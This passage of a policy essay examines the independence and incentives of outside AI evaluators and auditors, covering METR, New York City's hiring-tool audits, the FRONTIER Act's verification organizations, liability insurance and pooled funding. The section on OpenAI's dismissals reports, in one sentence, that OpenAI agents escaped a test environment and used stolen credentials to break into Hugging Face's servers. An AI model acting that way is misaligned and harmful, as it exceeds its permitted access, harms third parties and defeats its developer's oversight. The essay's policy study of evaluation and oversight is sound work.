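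Ownership can create a more direct conflict. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they evaluate. With Goodfire, an AI company holds equity in the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic. If this has any effect, it might make Goodfire too harsh rather than too lenient, much as CAC can now gain by rejecting coins from competing graders. Nothing suggests that it has affected Goodfire's work.

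In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a commercial partnership to help businesses adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Accenture is far too large to need this income to survive, but the team that sells Claude would presumably not welcome a damaging report from the team that evaluates it. A similar conflict arises in accounting when an audit firm also sells consulting services to the company it audits.

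Personal ties are harder to measure. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic if it followed accountants' independence rules, which bar them from auditing people they have lived with or dated.

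Gyges also rejects Anthropic's comparison of METR with the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, because a bank can't send its examiners away, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. This is a strong objection to treating METR as a regulator, but weaker evidence of bias, since strict rules on friendship would exclude many of the people who understand these models well enough to test them. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include both expertise and independence, which will often conflict in such a small field.

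Hopes of a future job could bias evaluators as much as friendship does. Developers and evaluators want people with similar skills, and a researcher who might apply to OpenAI next year has a reason not to embarrass it. This creates an opportunity for bias but doesn't show that individual researchers are biased. To find out whether lenient evaluators were more likely to be hired, someone would have to match evaluators' findings with records of their later jobs.

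### The OpenAI dismissals

An evaluator also depends on employees willing to talk to it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team.

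Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives each person's account. Korbak says OpenAI told him in conversation, but not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR had been his job.

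Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI gives a different account, saying that an investigation found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it has not published the specific violations.

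The two accounts are compatible on some points. Korbak could have broken a genuine rule about confidential information while doing his job, or OpenAI could have used a minor violation to punish him for being too open. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which happened. The claim that contact with METR played a part rests on Korbak's report of one conversation, and the reason Wang says she was given had nothing to do with METR.

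In a joint letter, the three denied any wrongdoing in their communication with METR and warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or limiting its access. OpenAI has not ended the work. METR published its test of OpenAI's monitoring systems two weeks after the letter, and OpenAI included METR in the agreements it announced in November.

Those agreements don't show whether employees now tell METR less. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, its staff know that a colleague who worked closely with METR lost his job and says that work was the reason. Employees who don't know what he did wrong may decide it is safest to answer only the questions METR asks. An auditor with a complete set of documents can still miss a lot if nobody tells it which ones matter.

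### Whether METR could be replaced

METR has worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gives it some of the advantages PSA has in card grading. Its name makes a developer's safety claims more credible, and it learns more about how these companies work from each assessment. A new evaluator may have better methods but lack the access needed to prove it. Readers can't easily compare the two when much of the evidence is secret.

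So far, reputation lock-in is only a possibility. OpenAI chose three other evaluators alongside METR, and Anthropic is in early discussions with several more, including Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes Apollo's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage in July 2026, and METR published a separate evaluation of the same model. Members of METR's staff have said that they don't want to discourage competitors, and that developers' reluctance to share information limits evaluation more than METR's capacity does.

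Developers can add evaluators more easily than card owners can switch graders, because a METR report doesn't lose value when Apollo Research publishes another one. Chatbot Arena is more like PSA, since every developer wants to appear on the leaderboard that everyone else watches. METR would face a harder test if a newcomer found a serious danger that METR had missed. Developers would then have to decide whether to give the newcomer access, and some might prefer METR because it had found less.

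## Laws that create a market for AI auditors

METR examines Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies agreed to it. A law can make outside audits compulsory, but someone still has to choose the auditor, pay for the work and notice when it is poor. Since 2023, New York City has required audits of software that helps employers screen job applicants, and its experience is early evidence of how companies respond to such laws.

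### New York City's hiring audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer or the tool's vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The city doesn't license auditors. Its rules exclude anyone who helped build, sell or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. But an auditor who hopes for repeat business from the vendor can still qualify.

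The audit mainly compares how often the tool recommends people from different groups. Suppose it recommends 40 percent of the men who apply and 30 percent of the women. The women's "impact ratio" is 0.75 (30 ÷ 40). Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The employer must post the ratios by sex, race and ethnicity on its website, along with the date of the audit and the source of the data. But Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law.

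For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for the required disclosures from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered. That is easy to conclude because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is used alone, counts for more than any other criterion or can overrule a human's judgment. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters make the final decision, and nobody outside the company can tell whether that is true.

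Jacob Metcalf, one of the researchers, told The Register in 2024 that some employers had paid for audits and then declined to post them when the numbers were bad, because their lawyers feared the federal discrimination agency more than the city. This works like grade shopping, except that the client needs only one grader. The 18 posted reports therefore probably made hiring tools look fairer than they were.

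*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 16 people working in or around the new audit business. Auditors had trouble getting data from clients and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The researchers concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system, and partly blamed industry lobbying that narrowed the definition of a covered tool. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem was, but they help explain why so few reports appeared.

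Fines under Local Law 144 run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts separately, so a year of violations could cost a company more than $500,000. But the New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints in two years. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline went to the wrong place. The department had found one violation among the 32 companies it checked, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

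Applicants were unlikely to complain about software they didn't know had screened them, so relying on complaints was bound to miss most violations. The comptroller urged the department to look for violations more actively. No later study seems to have repeated the students' count, so it is unclear whether more employers now post their audits. New York's record is strong evidence that employers avoid disclosure when enforcement is weak. But no one has published a backcheck of the audits themselves, so there is little evidence about whether the auditors were lenient.

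### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a more demanding system for companies that build the most advanced AI models. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte's office announced on July 23 in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill went from a discussion draft to this version in only seven weeks, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

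The July text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill would require all of them to publish a report on each new model, but only the larger ones would need an annual audit by outside auditors. The very largest would also need ongoing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a government license to assess AI developers.

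| | Annual audit | Ongoing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Developer's AI spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are its framework and practices good enough? |
| Who does the work | Any competent third party | A licensed IVO |
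| Who hires them | The developer | The developer |
| How often | Every year | A report at least every six months |
| Who gets the report first | The developer | The developer and the government at the same time |

The government could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Under the bill, officials must consider advances in efficiency when they set the computing threshold. But if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing, officials could not by themselves extend the law to those models.

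Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and an auditor reports annually on whether the developer substantially complied with it. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily, although federal rules would set minimum contents. The auditor and the developer must not hold a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The developer can still hire a different auditor the following year.

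An IVO has to judge whether the framework itself is adequate. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, such as a model giving people help with weapons that they couldn't find in public sources, or escaping its developer's control. An IVO would ask whether the company has reduced these risks enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh them.

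The IVO could request unredacted records, interview staff and examine models that the developer uses only internally. It would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer would explain how it intends to fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the fixes are adequate. If the IVO learned that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to say so. If it concluded that a catastrophic risk was imminent, it would have to refer the risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

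Sending the report to the government and the developer at the same time is an improvement on voluntary contracts because the developer couldn't persuade the IVO to soften a finished report before officials saw it. The developer could still discuss the findings with the IVO while the report was being written, and an IVO that wanted to keep the contract would have a reason to accommodate the developer.

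### Independent of the industry that pays

The bill requires a very large developer to "retain" an IVO, so the developer would choose its assessor and presumably pay it. The July text bans result-dependent fees for the annual audit but has no matching ban for IVOs. The text leaves their conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would have 180 days to write them. The rules must require IVOs to disclose their funding sources and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts. The Under Secretary could license an IVO only after finding that it had shown its independence from the AI industry.

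That would be hard to reconcile with how IVOs make money. Suppose six developers are large enough to need an IVO, and three IVOs each assess two of them for $10 million a year per client. Losing one client would halve an IVO's income. Even if its directors owned no AI stock and had no friends at either company, they would still have a strong reason to keep both clients happy. An IVO with other work could bear the loss more easily, but if that work also came from AI companies, it would create its own conflicts.

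The bill tries to counter this pressure with the threat of losing the license. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if its plan was misleading, if it departed seriously from that plan, if it lost its independence or if its methods became obsolete. The IVO could also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it showed that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

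This last rule gives an IVO a good reason to put unwelcome findings in writing. It might even encourage too many recommendations, since a long list of small worries would protect the IVO if one of them later proved serious. In the inequality q × L > G, the loss from exposure, L, would be nearly the IVO's whole business. But q could remain low, because acceptable mitigation depends on uncertain estimates of benefits and risks, and years might pass before an accident revealed a bad assessment.

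Officials may also hesitate to revoke a license when there are few other IVOs. With three IVOs, revoking one's license would send its clients to the other two, which might lack the staff to take them. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large accounting firms remained. When prosecutors pursued one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, they settled in 2005 instead of indicting it. Many observers thought they did so partly because they feared losing another large auditor.

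The bill gives the government ways to check an IVO without waiting for a disaster. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, which would amount to a backcheck. Unlike Gujarat's backchecks, these would not be random, and the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do them. Officials could demand the unredacted report, but the bill exempts the reports from public records requests, so outside researchers would have to work with redacted versions. Congress's auditors would report every year on how competitive and independent the IVO market was.

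Victims would have little legal recourse against a careless IVO. The July text would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except in cases of willful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO knowingly approved a dangerous model that then caused $2 billion in property damage but hurt nobody, the victims couldn't sue it. Some protection is sensible, because few organizations would accept a $10 million contract that exposed them to billions in claims. But this immunity is so broad that an IVO would have almost nothing to lose except its license.

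People who work on auditing disagree about how good the bill is. In a press release on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing, praised its "strong auditing provisions" but asked for further changes. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) called the bill a meaningful step but argued that it still lacked truly independent verification and records made as events happen. Without such records, an auditor who arrives after an incident can't check what a developer knew at the time.

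A more basic problem is that IVOs may not yet know how to do the job. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that the third-party audits and risk evaluations in a proposed federal framework relied on methods that did not exist yet. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by having each applicant propose its own methods and explain how it would update them. This leaves room for better methods, but two IVOs could examine the same company in ways that are hard to compare.

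### What changed after July

By early December, Trahan had put forward a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the least prescriptive of the major federal proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. It still relies on IVOs. Obernolte, who led the original bill with Trahan, had not formally joined the new one, though Trahan said they were still talking.

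The revision would leave stronger state laws in place. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the earlier version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including outside auditing and independent verification. One of its targets was the Illinois law that requires annual audits. If the revised approach survives, a state could try a stricter rule, such as having the state choose the auditor, without waiting for Congress.

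The market may arrive before any of these laws do. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. A deadline creates demand faster than auditors can gain experience. Developers that have to sign a contract within weeks may hire whoever is available, and later entrants could find it hard to displace those auditors.

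### State experiments and federal rivals

California considered licensing private verifiers before Congress did. SB 813, a failed bill that state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and in early versions it would have helped developers defend themselves against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would instead protect the IVOs from lawsuits. Some of SB 813's grounds for removing a certifier, including obsolete methods and lost independence, closely resemble those in the FRONTIER Act.

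Legal protection gives developers a reason to volunteer for certification, but a developer that mainly wants protection in court will look for the most lenient certifier whose certificate a judge will accept.

Connecticut has chosen a pilot, a smaller commitment than either bill. A pilot can show whether qualified verifiers exist, what they charge and whether companies cooperate. It will show much less about how accurate the verifiers are unless someone independently repeats part of their work.

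Anthropic's draft federal bill would ask less of evaluators. They would not need a license, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic circulated the draft among lawmakers, and Politico published it that same month. The bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security, an Anthropic spokesperson told AFP (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026).

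A good argument for leaving licenses out is that small nonprofits could start work immediately, and the first approved evaluators couldn't use the licensing rules to keep others out. But the government would have no license to revoke if an evaluator repeatedly missed obvious dangers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now. Whatever its motives for the draft, Anthropic has an interest in how much power these evaluators get, because it would be among the companies they examine.

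In the Senate, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model but would still leave much of the checking to IVOs. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

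A government evaluator doesn't need to win the next contract from the developer, so the developer can't get leniency by threatening to hire someone else. But officials face other pressures, since they can lose their budgets, answer to a president who wants a model released or hope for a job at the company they are examining. The government would also have to recruit people whom developers can pay far more, and most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to take effect. New York's hiring law shows that a public agency may lack the staff or interest to carry out a duty it has been given.

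### The case for competing verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea behind IVOs in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They want governments to set the outcomes AI companies must achieve, such as keeping a certain kind of accident below a certain rate. Companies would have to buy oversight from private regulators, which would compete to find the best ways of achieving those outcomes. The government would license the regulators and remove those that failed.

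Hadfield and Clark start from the difficulty governments have in keeping up with AI. A rule that prescribes a particular test can be out of date before it takes effect. A private regulator can change its test quickly, pay for scarce experts, and invest in a new technique that it hopes to sell to several clients. If a rival finds a cheaper way to detect the same danger, developers save money and the public is just as well protected. A single public agency has less reason to look for that improvement and no competitor to compare itself with.

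Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the White House, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that signed up with an approved private body would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a step toward a competitive market of verifiers. It argues that AI capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them.

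The obvious objection is that developers would hire their own auditors. As with vehicle inspections, a lenient IVO's report would meet the legal requirement as well as a strict one's. Hadfield and Clark therefore consider government oversight of the private regulators essential, but the draft from Clark's own company would drop the license.

Their answer works only if the government can measure outcomes. An agency can compare car safety regulators by counting crashes, but it can't wait to see which AI verifier's clients cause fewer catastrophes. It would have to judge verifiers by near misses, repeated tests and the quality of their reasoning, which requires much of the expertise that governments are said to lack. Still, checking a sample of another organization's assessments takes fewer experts than doing all of them, so there is still a case for private verifiers, though a weaker one.

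Private regulators' incentives also depend on how the government pays or punishes them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game-theory model to compare two schemes. In the first, regulators earn a reward only when they catch unsafe behavior. Developers then learn to behave well when a regulator is watching closely, so the regulator earns fewer rewards and has less reason to invest in better methods. In the second, regulators are paid unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. The second scheme does better in the model because a regulator that deters bad behavior still gets paid.

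The FRONTIER Act resembles the second scheme, since an IVO would keep its license and income unless the government found a serious failure. But in the model the government pays the reward, while under the bill the developer would pay it and could stop because the IVO had done its job well.

### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

Mandatory liability insurance would put insurers in charge of evaluating AI developers. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requiring AI companies to carry insurance against the harm they might cause. The insurer would need to judge how dangerous each developer was before setting a price. It could demand better security, hire its own evaluators or refuse to cover a model.

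An insurer that is too lenient risks its own money. Suppose a policy covers up to $500 million, and a careful developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a loss that large, for an expected cost of $500,000 a year. A careless developer with a 1 percent chance has an expected cost of $5 million a year. If the insurer treats the careless developer as careful to win its business, and charges it $1 million a year, the insurer loses $4 million a year on average. An IVO that makes the same mistake for a $1 million fee keeps the fee unless someone exposes the mistake.

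An insurer that pays for an AI evaluation has a reason to hire a strict evaluator, because a flattering report would lead it to set its premiums too low. The insurer also uses the result itself, which weakens the free-rider problem that pushed bond raters toward charging issuers. The closest parallel in card and coin grading is CAC, which may have to buy back an overgraded coin at the price it posted.

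The incentive is weaker than the averages suggest. Even the careless developer has about a 90 percent chance of avoiding a loss for ten years (0.99¹⁰). An underwriter whose bonus depends on this year's sales could earn a large one by charging too little, and might have left the company before the claim arrived. Insurers also compete for clients. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do less to reduce risk than their supporters expect, partly because they lack the information or because competitors would share the benefit of anything they learned.

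Catastrophes create a bigger gap in insurers' incentives, because an insurer with a $500 million limit pays the same amount whether an AI system causes $1 billion in damage or $50 billion. The insurer has a reason to prevent the accident but no further reason to keep the damage from growing once it passes $500 million. If the developer can't pay the rest, the victims or taxpayers will. Raising the limit helps only if insurers have enough capital to honor it.

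They also have little data. A car insurer can compare millions of drivers, many of whom crash, but no insurer has a long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Past losses may also be misleading when each new model has different abilities. Car crashes are mostly independent of one another, but if one AI model runs inside 10,000 companies, a single flaw could produce 10,000 claims on the same day.

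Insurers have responded by trying to reduce their exposure. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. A month earlier it had reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one source said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion property-damage threshold for catastrophic risk.

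A law requiring developers to buy insurance could bring some insurers back, since developers would have to pay whatever price the insurers set. It could also stop development altogether if no insurer offered a policy. That gives the government a reason to set the required amount of cover low, but a low requirement would also weaken the incentives.

Nuclear power offers a way around part of this problem. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout uses it as a model for AI and recommends requiring developers to insure against a limited liability. American nuclear plants buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, and the insurers inspect the plants. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to worry about its competitors' safety.

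A similar pool for AI would contain only a few developers, and one accident could hurt all of them when they were least able to pay. The nuclear insurers also never had to judge the safety of reactors alone, because a federal agency licenses every American reactor and keeps its own inspectors at the plants.

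## Rules that could protect AI evaluators from these pressures

Nobody yet inspects AI evaluators the way federal officials inspect nuclear plants, so most proposals try to change evaluators' incentives through rules about who chooses them, who pays them, what they must disclose and who repeats their work. No one seems to have tested these rules on AI evaluators in a controlled trial like the one in Gujarat, so the case for each rests on reasoning and evidence from other markets.

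### Dated standards and stored models

An AI evaluator could number and date each version of its standard and state the version on every result, unlike PSA, which leaves the date off its labels. Before adopting a new version, the evaluator would test one or two older models with it.

Suppose an evaluator rated a developer's 2025 model "moderate risk" under version 2 of its standard and rates the 2026 model "low risk" under version 3. If the 2025 model is also "low risk" under version 3, the newer model may be no safer than the old one. The change might be justified, for instance if version 2 counted harmless chemistry answers as dangerous, but the evaluator would have to explain it. Giving a new test to an old model is also more reliable than giving an old test to a new model, because the new model may have seen the questions during training.

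Retesting takes time that evaluators may not have. Kalkar and colleagues report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that leading developers release a new model about every two months. If testing one model takes three weeks, retesting two old ones as well brings the total to nine weeks, slightly longer than the gap between releases. The developer also has to keep the old models working with their original safeguards.

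Results also need an expiry date. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. Brundage and colleagues would tie each finding to a particular model version, set of safeguards and way of releasing the model, and downgrade it automatically after a material change. Nobody has settled what counts as material. If every small update canceled a result, few results would last a week, but if developers decided, they would probably describe most updates as minor. Unlike a collectibles grader, an evaluator whose results expire has no large stock of permanent grades to protect, so it can tighten its standard without angering thousands of owners.

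Re-evaluating old models can reveal changes in a test more easily than changes in an evaluator's judgment. Much of a risk report consists of opinions, such as whether a developer's monitoring is good enough, and someone who remembers last year's opinion will be tempted to repeat it. Kalkar and colleagues describe how forensic laboratories test their staff with simulated cases, which work best when the examiner can't tell them from real ones. An evaluator could likewise include an old case file in its current work, with the names and dates removed, although specialists would often recognize the model.

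### Assigned evaluators and pooled fees

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers no longer choose their evaluators. A law would make AI companies pay into a common fund, with larger fees for more complex work. An administrator independent of both developers and evaluators would invite approved evaluators to bid for each assessment with a plan of the tests they would run. The administrator would reject technically weak or insecure plans before comparing prices, and would rotate the work or hold a competition if several evaluators qualified. A developer could object that its assigned evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a skill, but couldn't pick a replacement.

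The fund would pay evaluators for completing stages of the work, whatever they concluded. One such stage might be handing over evidence that others can inspect. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating assessments, and neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto its use. This goes further than American accounting rules. Public companies pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects their auditors, but they still choose the auditors themselves.

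Funding is probably the easy part. If six very large developers each paid $10 million a year for assessments and another $2 million for the reserve, the fund would collect $72 million. A developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for ongoing assessment, would pay less than half a percent of that spending. Keeping the administrator honest would be harder, because it would hand out the assignments and evaluators would need to please it instead of developers. An administrator that wanted to avoid conflict could keep passing over the evaluator that caused the most trouble. Published rules and a yearly outside review of the assignments would make this easier to notice.

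Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a voluntary fund that could start sooner. Frontier developers would pool their money, and their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would bring together the founding members and provide the first payment. This would make an evaluator's income less dependent on any one developer, but a developer that disliked the results could leave the fund. The forum's own *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes a more modest role for outsiders, with members using outside assessments "where appropriate."

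An irrevocable trust would stop developers from taking their money back. Meta set one up for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, and initially put in $130 million to cover six years. Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still depends on Meta for more money when the trust runs low. A trust like this protects an evaluator from retaliation in the short term, but the evaluator may become more cautious as the next payment approaches.

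### What AEF-1 and *Frontier AI Auditing* ask for

The evaluators have written rules for themselves. In December 2025 METR, Transluce, SecureBio and five other organizations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, whose AEF-1 is the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. AEF-1 bars payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts, including financial dependence on a developer. Anyone who directly owns shares in the developer, or whose immediate family does, cannot take part in the evaluation.

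AEF-1 also covers working conditions, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes. The evaluator must at least be free to ask the model any question, and ideally should be able to see its internal workings. It also needs enough computing power and time to follow up on surprises, and control over the scope, the methods and how it presents the results. These conditions make a rushed or stage-managed test easier to recognize.

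These rules apply once a developer has given an evaluator access, but Adan and colleagues argue that independence also depends on an evaluator's ability to continue its work. They examined documents from twelve African AI evaluation projects and found that groups that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing, data, funding or model access were at most partly independent. Most of these projects tested how well models handle African languages and settings rather than testing for catastrophic dangers, but METR is in a similar position when it designs a test for an unreleased model that only Anthropic can provide.

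Brundage and colleagues ask for more than AEF-1 in most respects. Auditors would avoid depending on any one client for a material share of their revenue and would keep auditing and consulting strictly separate. Developers would hire them on standard terms, which makes it harder to shop for an auditor willing to accept less access. Brundage and colleagues are more lenient about stock ownership, because so many experts own stock. Only the lead auditor would be barred from owning stock in the company being audited, while other team members could take part if they disclosed their holdings.

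They also say that banning result-based fees is not enough. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 toward other ways of paying evaluators, and list insurers, funds run by regulators, industry levies and the businesses that use AI as possible sources. They recommend none of these because there is too little evidence to choose among them.

### What one client is worth

If an evaluator has revenue of $20 million a year and 40 percent of it comes from one developer, keeping that developer for three more years is worth $24 million, which is G in the condition q × L > G. If exposure of a lenient report would cost the evaluator $60 million (L), strictness is more profitable only when the chance of exposure (q) is above 40 percent. A rule that limited each client to 10 percent of revenue would cut G to $6 million and lower that threshold to 10 percent.

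| Arrangement | Future fees at stake (G) | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|
| One client supplies 40 percent of revenue | $24 million | 40% |
| Five clients supply 20 percent each | $12 million | 20% |
| No client supplies more than 10 percent | $6 million | 10% |
| A fund assigns the work at a flat fee | Close to zero | Close to zero |

The required chance matches the client's share of revenue because the evaluator stands to lose $60 million, exactly three years of revenue. If the evaluator kept half its business after a scandal, the two required chances would double to 80 and 20 percent.

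If an evaluator can get no more than 10 percent of its fees from any one client, it needs at least ten clients, and there are not ten very large AI developers. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions usually set the limit at 10 or 15 percent and that frontier AI may need a higher one. An evaluator could also meet the cap by testing software for banks and hospitals, but the team that examines frontier models might still depend on two clients for its jobs. A new evaluator usually starts with a single client, so a strict cap would protect established evaluators from new competitors. Exempting newcomers for two or three years would avoid this, but an evaluator is probably most eager to please clients in those years.

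Repeating some assessments can make up for a looser cap. Suppose a second evaluator redoes a randomly chosen fifth of all assessments and recognizes half of the lenient ones it redoes. Each lenient report then has a 10 percent chance of being exposed. An evaluator that issued six lenient half-yearly reports would have about a 47 percent chance of being caught at least once in three years (1 − 0.9⁶), enough to deter even the evaluator with a 40 percent client. With yearly reports, the chance would be only 27 percent. Both figures assume that the checks are independent, but a second evaluator that misses a problem once may well miss it again.

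Even with caps and checks, an evaluator's staff could still hope for a job at the developer. A cooling-off period would make them wait, perhaps a year, before joining a company they had assessed, and would make former employees of a developer wait before assessing it. If the evaluator in the example lost ten people a year and paid each of them $300,000 to sit out the year, it would spend 15 percent of its revenue on these payments. Without this pay, many of the best candidates would never become evaluators.

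Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI, so long waiting periods could leave some jobs undone. They would let recent employees of a developer do narrow technical work under a lead auditor without such ties. They admit that the lead auditor could be in charge in name only while a subcontractor does all the work, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved financial audits.

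### Why bounties for problems can backfire

Bova and colleagues found that paying evaluators for each problem they find, an obvious cure for leniency, can backfire because companies behave well when a thorough auditor is watching and leave it nothing to find. In their model, a thorough auditor spends 1 unit more than a careless one and catches unsafe companies 60 percent of the time, while a careless auditor never catches any.

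If the government pays a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company an auditor catches, the thorough auditor collects nothing and ends up 1 unit behind a careless one. Auditors therefore stop investing in better methods, and the companies go back to cutting corners.

If the government instead pays every auditor 1.2 units and takes the money back after a miss, the thorough auditor ends up with 0.2 units more than the careless one. This advantage exists only if the payment exceeds the extra cost of thorough work. Mixing the two schemes made the results worse.

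Bova and colleagues also worry that bounties would tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent problems, and Kalkar and colleagues oppose extra pay for finding more failures. Bounties work for ordinary software bugs, but there the company offers the money itself and isn't punished for the bugs people find.

The better scheme depends on the government being able to discover what an auditor missed. Bova and colleagues assume that it can, but this may be the hardest part for frontier AI. The scheme also became less effective when they reduced the number of AI companies from 50 to about 10, which is closer to the real market. Few auditors may want to enter a business in which one miss could wipe out their income. The model is therefore more useful as an argument against bounties than as a plan for paying evaluators.

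### A register of every engagement

A developer can shop for a grade by hiring three evaluators, dropping the two that raise doubts in the first month and publishing the third one's favorable report. Readers see only that report. A public register would expose this if it listed every engagement before the work began. Each entry would name the developer, the evaluator, the model and the question to be answered, and would stay open until someone added a result or explained why the work had stopped.

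Brundage and colleagues recommend writing down the questions, measurements and criteria for success before any results come in, as many scientists do. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record a plan first and justify later changes. They want evaluators to be free to conclude that they had too little evidence, so that a developer can't secure a pass by withholding information. The plan should also say how many times the evaluator will run each test, because the same model can give different answers to the same question, and a developer could ask for another run in the hope of a better result.

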